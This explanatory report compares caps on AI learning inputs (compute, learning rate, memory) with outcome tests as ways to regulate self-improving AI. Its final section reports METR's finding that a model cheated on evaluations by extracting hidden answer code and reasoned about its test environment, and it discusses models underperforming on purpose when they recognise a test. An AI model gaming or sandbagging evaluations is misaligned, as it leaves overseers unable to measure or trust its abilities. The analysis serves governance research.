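# Limits on learning rate, update volume and memory size as stand-ins for AI capability growth

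## What a deployed AI system can change about itself, and what a rule could limit

An input-side limit caps a quantity that goes into an AI system's learning or memory, such as the number of adjustments an operator makes to the model or the amount of text the system may store. An inspector can check compliance by reading a training log or a disk quota, without testing what the system can do afterwards. People are interested in these limits because of proposals to prohibit AI that improves itself. Many AI products keep changing after release, so a prohibition has to distinguish routine adaptation from the growth in ability that worries its supporters, and numerical caps on learning are one way to do that.

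Several prominent statements don't draw that line. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, demands that nobody design systems that can "autonomously self-improve". The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), would bar any system from improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) more narrowly targets "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI round after round with no person involved) that nobody can monitor and halt.

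These wordings don't clearly permit or forbid at least one product already in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' responses to its output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that repeats as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text, each about three-quarters of an English word) from live sessions, turns users' responses into a reward signal, adjusts the model, runs a set of evaluations and releases the new version. People designed this loop and can stop it, so the Rome wording probably permits it. Under IDAIS's wording, the answer depends on whether one standing approval covers every later cycle. Under the Pro-Human wording, it depends on what "autonomously" means when the reward comes from customers.

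Forbidding all updates would also do damage. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that deployed models need regular updating to keep working properly, because conditions change and a frozen model gradually becomes less suited to them. For example, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe how weekly retraining lets Airbnb's customer-support system keep up with new policies, new product features and shifting customer preferences.

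*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a usable definition. It defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes its own parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its experience, to perform better later. The change has to persist, and the system has to start at least some of the learning itself. The paper calls learning "passive" when only outside data or an outside schedule triggers it, and "active" when the system initiates it. This distinction is useful, but a rule concerned with growing ability also needs some measure of an update's size, because a passive update can be enormous, while an active one can be as small as a saved note that a customer prefers email.

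### Three places where a system can change

This section uses an invented example, a travel company's customer-service agent loosely modelled on Airbnb's. The agent is built around a language model, a program that computes a likely next token from the tokens before it. The model's response to a given text depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are several billion numbers set by training. Every Sunday the company's engineers fine-tune the model on the past week's 5,000 tickets. During the week the agent writes notes about customers and cases, and it can add small programs to its own toolkit.

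The Sunday job changes the **weights**. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data than the original training used. The training program runs the model on a batch of tickets, measures how far its replies are from replies that staff approved, and works out for each weight which direction of change would lower the error. Then it takes a gradient step, which in its simplest form is

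w_new = w_old − η · g

where g is the gradient (the direction in which error rises fastest) and η is the learning rate, the number that sets how large the step is. In practice the training software usually rescales g first. Engineers who want to save memory often use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. They can also replace the approved replies with a score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own attempts, an automatic check marks them (does the refund match the billing system?), and each step makes the successful attempts more likely.

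Notes change the **memory store and context**. Context is the text the model takes in at once: the company's instructions, the ticket, and whatever the software has looked up. It disappears when the ticket closes. A memory store is text, code or data that the system saves outside its weights and reads back later. If a customer explains on Tuesday that she needs her invoices in German, the agent can save that line and read it back in March without any change to its weights. A store can also hold strategies and code snippets. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a curated file of them, uses the file to answer each query, and then updates it.

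New tools change the **scaffold**, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Our agent might write a script that computes refunds under the company's cancellation rules and call it from then on. Its procedure might also gain a step in which a second copy of the model checks each reply. Researchers often divide the scaffold further. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists tools and workflow as separate directions of change, alongside model and memory. For a rule-writer, this finer division matters less than the overlap between categories. A refund script saved for later use, for example, belongs to both the memory store and the scaffold.

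Of a deployed system's weights, memory and scaffold, the weights currently usually change least. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) define continual learning as a model's ability to acquire and use knowledge throughout its life. They say current language models largely lack this ability because training on new tasks tends to erode skill at old ones. Cursor notes that, in contrast to its own practice, most providers release a new model only every few months. Between releases, most changes are to memory and scaffold.

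### The quantities a rule could cap

Seven quantities are candidates for a limit. Four of them (gradient steps, training tokens, parameters changed and compute) measure update volume, or how much training changes a model. Learning rate sets the size of each step, storage is the size of the memory store in bytes, and context length is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token.

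These sizes assume that the travel company's agent runs on the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model and that each ticket comes to 1,000 tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents this family of open models in unusual detail. The example uses three passes over the data, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, as Zhao and colleagues did when training their reply-writing model. The other values in the middle column are calculated or are plausible guesses, and those in the right-hand column come from the K2 Team's figures.

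| Quantity | Unit | The agent's weekly update, or its use | Original training, or the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | none | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ at its peak |
| Gradient steps | count | about 235 | 1.1 million |
| Training tokens | tokens | 15 million | 21.9 trillion |
| Parameters changed | count | 44 million, with a typical LoRA add-on | all 9 billion |
| Compute | FLOP | at most 6 × 10¹⁷ | about 9 × 10²³ |
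| Storage | bytes | 50 million, growing by 1 million a week | no memory store; the weights take up 18 billion |
| Context length | tokens | about 11,000 in use | up to 524,288 |

Measured in tokens or compute, the weekly update is roughly a millionth of the training that produced the model. The gap is wider for larger models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lists 32 trillion training tokens and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training compute comes to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Context windows now reach a million tokens in some open models, including the one described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

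However, a rule that exempted anything called "fine-tuning" would exempt very large updates as well as small ones. After the original training, the K2 Team ran supervised fine-tuning on its 7-billion-parameter model with 250 billion tokens, almost 17,000 times as many as our agent uses on a Sunday.

Storage and context length also need to be treated separately. Airbnb's system searches a collection of about ten thousand documents, narrows it to 75 candidates, and gives the model the best eight. A cap on context length would limit how many documents the model reads per ticket, but not how large the collection could grow. Scaffold changes fit the table worst, because a refund script, for example, takes up a few kilobytes and changes none of the training quantities.

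A cap also needs a defined period, because the same number sets a different limit per update than per year. At 235 steps a week, the agent takes about 12,000 steps in a year, and a model that changes every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions in that time.

### Limits on inputs, tests of outcomes, and two kinds of error

Instead of capping inputs, a rule could require an outcome test, which measures what the system can do after a change. Cursor runs one before each Composer release to catch models that have become worse. Under a safety rule, the test would instead check for a capability gain, which is an increase in what the system can do when someone uses it well. Becoming able to find security holes in the booking site would be a capability gain for the agent, while apologising more often would only change what it tends to do. A rule can also combine the two approaches by using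 an input threshold to trigger an obligation, such as a fresh evaluation, without forbidding anything.

An input-side limit uses a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one the rule is meant to limit. Let q be the measured input, c its cap, Δ the capability gain, and d the largest gain the rule is meant to allow. A false pass occurs when q ≤ c but Δ > d, and a false alarm occurs when q > c but Δ ≤ d.

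Both could happen at the travel company. Suppose an engineer connects the agent to a tool that runs code on the company's servers. The weights don't change and the store grows by only a few kilobytes, so the agent stays within every cap in the table, but it can now do things it couldn't do before. Goemans and colleagues argue that governance built around the model is prone to this kind of miss. Suppose instead that the company changes its name and retrains the agent on 500,000 old tickets rewritten in the new house style. Training tokens rise a hundredfold and exceed the cap, although the retraining changes only the company name and the tone in the agent's replies.

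Lowering c detects some cases that would have falsely passed, but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Both errors can be rare at once only if q and Δ are tightly related, so much of the dispute over input-side limits is an empirical one about how tight that relation is for each quantity. More frequent updates also produce more false alarms. If one in a hundred updates triggers a false alarm, a model updated weekly has one about every two years, and a model updated every five hours has about 17 a year.

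Outcome tests also make both kinds of error. The false pass to worry about is a test that misses an ability the model has.

### Teaching an ability and bringing one out

That possibility exists because a model can have an ability and seldom show it. Bringing out such a latent ability, through better prompting, better tools or a little training, is called elicitation. If the agent scores far higher on refund calculations after a Sunday update, the training may have taught it something new, or made reliable something it already did occasionally. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats this distinction as essential for evaluating capabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines it in terms of a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours the model can practically produce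 within a finite budget of attempts and search. Training counts as elicitation if it shifts probability among behaviours already in that set, and as capability creation if it enlarges the set.

Their mathematics shows why the two are easy to confuse. Much reinforcement learning maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from the original model. At the optimum of that objective, the odds of response a against response b are

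new odds = old odds × exp[(R_a − R_b) / β]

where R_a and R_b are the rewards. Say the original model gets a certain refund right once in 200 tries, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the model that was right once in 200 tries is right more than 99 per cent of the time. An observer who had looked at one answer before and one after would swear that the model had learned to calculate refunds. With a starting chance of one in a trillion, the same training leaves the right answer at about one in 45 million, and no observer would notice anything.

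Li and Liu hold that a higher score alone cannot show whether training added new abilities or amplified existing ones. Knowing the training method doesn't settle the question either, because imitation can add new abilities if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can merely amplify existing ones. They also concede that accessible support has no unique measure, because it varies with the budget. A skill that appears once in a thousand attempts is within reach of a user who can make a thousand attempts and check the results, but not of one who asks once.

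Under the definition of capability gain above, pure elicitation adds nothing, because the ability was already present. This is a problem for a rule on self-improvement, because if evaluators missed the ability before release, the people exposed to it first encounter it after the update, just as they would a new ability. The size of the update may also be misleading. A cap on gradient steps based on how much training it takes to teach a skill could be far too high if eliciting an existing one takes much less.

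## The case for limiting the inputs to learning

Supporters of input-side limits concede that counting inputs is a crude way to gauge ability. They defend the limits because an operator knows how much compute an update will use before starting it, but can find out what the updated system can do only by testing it afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, makes this argument in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Its Technical Governance Team grants that a limit on capabilities themselves would be ideal, but argues that people can measure capabilities only once a model exists, and "by then it might be too late", because a dangerous enough system may be impossible to contain.

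A number also leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "autonomously self-improve". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty behind MIRI's thresholds, points out that numerical caps are common in international agreements and prevent disputes over qualitative wording. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A cap on compute is also hard to exceed by accident because developers can estimate the total before training begins, whereas they could cross a capability threshold without expecting to.

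The more an inspector trusts the records, the easier it is to check the count. At the travel company, the inspector can read a training log, but checking between rival states requires tracking chips and stationing inspectors in data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose.

### Stunting and artificial stupidity

The idea of restricting an AI's resources predates current language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "stunting", or limiting an AI's intellectual faculties or the information it can access, to keep it too weak to escape its makers' control. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to that part of the book, lists processing speed and memory among the things Bostrom would limit. Bostrom thought the right level would be hard to find, since an AI stunted enough to be safe might not be useful, and a more useful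 one might be able to improve itself beyond anyone's control. He also doubted that withholding information would work well, because a strong AI can infer a lot from very little.

Bostrom's early list of control methods included both input limits and outcome tests. The tests, called "tripwires", are run without the AI's knowledge, and the AI is shut down if it crosses some boundary. The reading-group guide adds that stunting and similar methods mostly gain time, because someone less careful can build an unrestricted system. Another reader noticed that an AI that cannot change its own program code might still build a stronger intelligence in its data. An agent that saves strategies and scripts to a memory store already does a modest version of this.

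Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, put numbers on the idea. They wanted to hold an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad competence of a person, at or below the level of an average human. Without deliberate limits, they argued, it could become superintelligent and people could lose control of it. Their main recommendations concern memory:

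- **Storage** should be about 10 Mb, a figure they took from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. They call anything above 10 Gb unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12 Gb and a machine that stored it would have permanent access to all human knowledge.
- **Working memory** should hold only two or three pointers to items in the long-term store, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.
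- **Retrieval and decisions** should be no faster than a person's. The machine would take longer over a choice with more possible outcomes, as people do.

*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) classifies this approach as "substrate-dependent", since it tunes the machine's hardware to match properties of the human brain. This makes it a weak guide to current systems, because the caps come from human biology and early guesses about conversation, not from a measured relation between a machine's memory and its ability. For example, the travel company's agent has a 50-megabyte store of customer notes, which already exceeds the recommended size, whether "Mb" means megabits or megabytes. The 18 gigabytes of weights in its model exceed the size that Trazzi and Yampolskiy call unsafe, but a model of this size is nowhere near superintelligent.

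Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a cap on operations per second may fail because an AGI's algorithms could be more efficient than the brain's, and that hardware limits may keep a machine from thinking faster than people without keeping it from thinking better. An AGI could also buy more computing power online or rewrite itself, so they add a separate rule against self-modification, which developers might write into the system or support by encrypting its code. They admit that the rule might be very hard to enforce, and that a machine under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent. The rule is a particular problem for anyone who wants a memory cap to define prohibited self-improvement, because it assumes that the line between permitted and prohibited change already exists.

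### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It limits training by compute:

| Threshold | Training compute | Consequence | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
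|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10²² FLOP | the developer must declare larger runs, get approval and accept monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Strict post-training | 10²³ FLOP | the agreement prohibits larger post-training runs | 73 days |
| Strict | 10²⁴ FLOP | the agreement prohibits all larger training runs | 730 days |

The draft counts any process that optimises a model's parameters as training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any training that follows a model's original training, and it also covers all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Adding a notes file, a longer context or a new tool doesn't change any parameters, so none of the thresholds apply.

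Before a training run above the monitored threshold, a developer would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and would have to approve it in writing. The coalition's technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause. It could also make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP.

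The times in the table come from dividing the total compute by the speed of the chips. An H100, an AI processor made by Nvidia, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision that Scher and colleagues assume, and they expect a training run to use half of that. For the strict threshold, this gives

time = 10²⁴ / (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because the agreement would let people keep clusters up to that size outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. A two-year run would be longer than any so far, and MIRI thinks that others might detect it. The table's figure of 73 days for post-training follows from the same assumptions, and a patient group could keep 16 chips running for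 that long. The 16-chip limit therefore protects much less against prohibited changes to an existing model than against prohibited training from scratch.

MIRI set the thresholds below the training compute of the leading models of the time. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that a run at the strict threshold would cost about a million dollars. People could keep using existing models, including those above the threshold. MIRI accepts that a low limit would sacrifice valuable uses, and that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires. It compares this uncertainty to driving in fog towards a cliff without knowing how far away it is, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

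### Why MIRI counts FLOP, and what else the count needs

Scher and colleagues "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system," but they propose limiting compute instead. They give four reasons, adapted from Erben and colleagues (2025). Training compute correlates reasonably well with capability, especially if methods stay the same. Developers can measure it before they deploy a model and estimate it before they train one. Outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips. It also reflects the money and equipment a developer needs.

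MIRI concedes three limitations, citing earlier work on compute thresholds, including papers by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler. Better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model from less compute. Researchers know much less about how compute used after the original training, or while a model is answering, affects performance. They also haven't settled which operations to count. The uncertainty about post-training matters most for deployed systems, because all their weight updates happen after the original training.

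Scher and colleagues don't rely on compute caps alone because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about four years and two months, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Developers could then train, without approval, a model as capable as one the agreement now prohibits. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

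The agreement therefore restricts training and also research into methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train, ways of training across scattered computers that would escape monitoring, and more efficient AI chips. The list of approved methods helps enforce these research restrictions, because a new algorithm in a monitored run would be evidence of prohibited research. Scher and colleagues call the restrictions regrettable but necessary, because capabilities could still improve through better algorithms if the agreement limited only compute.

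MIRI says that even with research controls, the world "would be taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence. A commenter on the version that MIRI posted to the online forum LessWrong thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day, and the commenter concludes that a sensible plan shouldn't depend on enforcing such a limit. If 10²⁰ FLOP is enough, counting compute gives almost no protection, however accurately inspectors do it.

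### What these caps would allow a deployed system to do

MIRI distinguishes between a threshold meant to prevent superintelligence, which is MIRI's own aim, and one meant to stop any model from becoming more capable than those that already exist, which might appeal to someone worried about job losses. A rule that separates routine adaptation from notable capability gains has a third aim. It has to detect changes in systems well below the frontier, such as a customer-service agent becoming able to find security holes.

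For that purpose, the post-training cap is far too high. The travel company's Sunday update uses about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a single run at the cap would contain as much training as roughly 160,000 of these updates, or about 3,000 years of them. That run could train the company's 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens, about a ninth of its original training. Even the K2 Team's supervised fine-tuning on 250 billion tokens used only about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the cap, so a company could teach its agent a great deal and still be far from the limit.

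The draft has another gap. Its definition of a training run doesn't settle whether a year of frequent small updates counts as one run or many. Cursor's loop uses billions of tokens per cycle. If its model were as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, training on 5 billion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the monitored threshold. A year of five-hour cycles, or about 1,750 cycles, would take about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 26 times the post-training cap.

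None of this counts against the agreement as a way to prevent superintelligence. MIRI can set the cap c high because it wants to catch only an enormous gain, but a rule that has to catch a modest gain needs a much lower cap.

To allow an ordinary Sunday's training but catch any week with more than ten times as much, a regulator would need a cap of about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a week, roughly 1/16,000 of MIRI's post-training cap. Unlike the MIRI thresholds, the cap would have to add up successive updates to the same model, so that a company couldn't split a large update into small ones. It would also have to account for the model's size, because 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is enough to train the agent's model on 150 million tokens but a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only about 21 million. A limit set as a share of the model's original training compute would adjust for this. For the agent's model, the cap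 is about seven millionths of that compute.

At this level, the advantages MIRI claims for counting weaken. One H100 could reach the cap in under two hours, so an engineer who left a job running overnight could exceed it by accident. Tracking chips wouldn't help inspectors either, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to locate. Inspectors would have to rely on the company's own logs. The retraining on 500,000 tickets that changed only the agent's house style would exceed the cap tenfold, while an update that taught it something dangerous from a few thousand well-chosen examples would pass. The company could also keep improving its methods, since nobody proposes to ban research into customer-service software, and each improvement would let the agent gain more ability within the same cap.

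The argument from timing is also somewhat weaker for routine updates. A superintelligent system might cause irreversible harm before anyone finished testing it, but the travel company can keep Sunday's model off its live service, test it on Monday and delete it if something looks wrong. A regulator of routine updates also has to weigh each false alarm against a more limited harm, whereas MIRI can justify many false alarms because it believes that one false pass could kill everyone. The timing argument is stronger for memory, which the agreement leaves out, because a note or script that the agent saves on Tuesday may affect its next reply, with no pause for a test.

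The clear advantage of the lower cap is that people can calibrate it by experiment. A regulator could ask a company to make updates of many different sizes, measure how much each adds to the agent's abilities, and set the cap from the results. By contrast, nobody can safely train a series of superintelligences to find out how much compute each one takes. Experiments with very small updates matter because, if a few gradient steps can produce a large gain, any cap that allows routine updates will also allow that gain.

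### The caps that nobody has proposed

No published proposal appears to cap the learning rate, memory store or context length of current AI systems by name. Trazzi and Yampolskiy come closest on memory. They propose limiting the storage and working memory of a hypothetical AGI, and working memory roughly corresponds to context length. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition restrict how fast chips compute and how fast they move data to and from memory. Those restrictions would help inspectors tell training from ordinary use, but wouldn't limit how much a system can store or read.

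The published arguments for input-side limits therefore mainly support counting training compute at very large scale. Some of the reasoning also applies to the other quantities, because an operator can fix a learning rate, a disk quota or a context limit before the system runs. The claim that training compute roughly tracks capability applies less readily to them, because MIRI supports it with research on training compute. That research doesn't estimate how much ability a system gains from another gigabyte of notes or a doubled learning rate.

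## The case for testing what the system can do

People who want to restrict self-improving AI worry about what it may become able to do, so the most direct rule is one that measures that. An outcome test measures an ability regardless of how the system gained it, so it works in both of the travel company cases where input-side limits fail. Once an engineer connects the code-running tool, a tester can give the agent a copy of the booking site and see that it finds more security holes than it did last week. The large retraining changes only the agent's tone, so the agent finds no more holes than before and the update can go ahead.

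Limits based on tests stay useful longer than caps on compute, which have to fall as algorithms improve. A limit on how well a system can find security holes still applies however little compute training takes, although testers have to keep writing new problems.

Medical regulators already oversee learning software largely this way. Two papers from 2026 propose related schemes for AI services and for agents that rewrite parts of themselves.

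### Medical devices that change under an agreed plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that keeps learning from new patients would need authorisation repeatedly. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews a set of future changes once, together with the tests they must pass, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

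The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact. In the December 2024 version, FDA said that each change should be specific and have its own performance test. The test data should be new to the algorithm and should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. Updates could be automatic and could happen yearly or continuously, but FDA suggested that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic ones. A manufacturer that departed from the agreed method would probably need a new authorisation.

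The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, says in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that acceptance criteria for a change should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The manufacturer also needs a mechanism that keeps a change out of the product if it fails to meet those criteria.

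Suppose a program flags suspicious moles in photographs. The manufacturer's plan for updating it might allow retraining every quarter, provided that the new version still catches at least 92 per cent of melanomas in images not used in training and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that fails this test doesn't reach patients, and the plan needn't limit the number of gradient steps. FDA also reviews how the manufacturer manages its data and retrains the model, so the test isn't the only check.

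This works partly because the device has one job. Every change under a plan has to stay within the original intended use, so reviewers know what to measure. But the travel company's agent is built on a general-purpose language model, and a test of refunds and cancellations wouldn't reveal that it had become able to break into websites. Device regulators also welcome improvement and use acceptance criteria mainly to catch deterioration. A rule on capability growth would need an upper limit too, and would have to cover abilities the product has no reason to use.

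IMDRF also expects plans to lengthen preparation and complicate reviews, and says that a revised plan will probably need authorisation again. Some companies still misjudge which changes need a new submission. FDA official Jessica Paulsen told a 2025 conference that the agency keeps receiving plans for changes that never needed one, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

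### Triggers for services that change without notice

AI services change in more ways than most medical devices do, and customers often don't hear about it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model customers were using was the one tested. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases.

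European law already requires a new assessment after some changes. Under the EU's AI Act, as Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the provider of a high-risk system has to repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Abraham and Bucknall object that regulators rarely attach clear behavioural thresholds to terms like this one. They propose three triggers instead:

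| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | a shift beyond a set threshold on a group of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | responses to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | update the documentation |
| Component | a change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget for answers, or tokenizer | log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

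At the travel company, the new house style would probably set off only the drift trigger, and the company would only have to update its documentation, which is a sensible requirement for a harmless change. Connecting the code tool would set off the component trigger, which doesn't depend on the size of the change or on any test. Memory is a harder case because saving a script changes what the retrieval system can find but not the retrieval system itself, and the proposal leaves unclear whether that counts.

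A provider can't know whether its system has crossed the capability threshold until it runs the benchmarks, so somebody still has to test after every change, at least briefly. Abraham and Bucknall also leave open where the thresholds should lie and which behaviours matter. They warn that providers may tune their systems to a fixed set of test prompts while behaviour changes on other prompts. Rotating the test prompts, or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

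Outsiders face legal obstacles as well. Six of the nine companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, and the paper proposes legal protection for people who benchmark in good faith. The technical obstacle looks easier to remove. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later check that the version in use is the one that passed.

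### A statistical rule for updates an agent writes itself

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a rule for agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory, tools or workflow. The agent can propose what it likes, but it doesn't control the process that decides whether the change becomes permanent:

1. The operator freezes the proposed version so that nobody can adjust it during the test.
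2. Testers draw a fresh sample of tasks that nobody used to create or tune the update.
3. They compare the new version with the current one on a main objective, and with a fixed older version, the reference, on each ability they want to protect.
4. The update passes if the gain on a main objective exceeds one margin and no protected ability falls by more than another. It must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on which tools the agent may use.
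5. The operator releases it to a small share of users before making it permanent.

Scores run from 0 to 1. If d̄ is the average difference between the two versions over n tasks, and e is the accepted chance of error, the rule uses a cautious estimate of the difference:

L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n)

To pass, the update needs L ≥ δ on at least one main objective and L ≥ −ε on every protected ability, where δ is the required gain and ε is the largest tolerated loss. Suppose the agent's refund score rises by 0.08, δ is 0.05 and e is 0.005. With 20,000 tasks, L is about 0.057 and the update passes. With 2,000 tasks, L is only about 0.007, so the result is inconclusive and the current version stays in place.

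Lonkar also subtracts a correction for graders that score too generously, which testers estimate by having a more trusted procedure score a separate calibration sample. In one simulation, the automatic grader overstated every gain by 0.25. The correction reduced the number of simulated campaigns in which the rule accepted at least one harmful update from 2,997 of 3,000 to zero. The correction fails if the calibration sample is unrepresentative. When the grader's bias was 0.25 in the test but only 0.05 in the calibration sample, the rule accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. Lonkar has tried the rule only in statistical simulations, not on a working agent.

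As a limit on self-improvement, the rule has an obvious gap, because it demands a gain and puts no ceiling on it. An update that greatly improved the agent's hacking would pass as long as its refund score rose enough, its protected abilities held up and no fixed check stood in the way. The mathematics is easy to reverse, though. For each restricted ability, testers could calculate a cautious upper estimate,

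U = d̄ + √(2 ln(1/e) / n)

and accept the update only if U ≤ d, where d is the largest gain the regulator allows. The correction would then have to guard against graders that are too harsh, since they would hide a gain.

### What a test can miss

All of these schemes rely on test scores, and a score is only a lower bound on ability. It records what a model did with particular testers, prompts and tools, in a limited number of attempts. If a model finds a type of security hole once in 1,000 attempts on average, testers who try 100 times have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. They would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

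Comparing two versions solves part of the problem. Let S be the measured score and h the hidden ability that the test fails to elicit. Then

true gain = (S_new − S_old) + (h_new − h_old)

If h stays the same, it cancels out, and the comparison is accurate even though both scores are too low. But an update can change h. Training that helps the agent follow instructions may raise its score on security problems by more than its ability has grown, and training that makes it refuse such problems may lower its score while its ability grows. Testers can reduce the second error by testing a version without the refusals. OpenAI supplied both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, for a June 2026 evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

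A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test could do worse on purpose, and a larger sample wouldn't expose it, though METR's observation isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol hid its abilities. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

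GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour included cheating on the test itself. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. On some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

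| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust, partly because the suite is running out of hard tasks. The longest take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation well beyond any task in the test. METR relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

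Measurements were imprecise even when the tasks were hard enough. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model that it considered an incremental improvement, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. If an update had doubled the estimate, the new figure would still have fallen within that interval.

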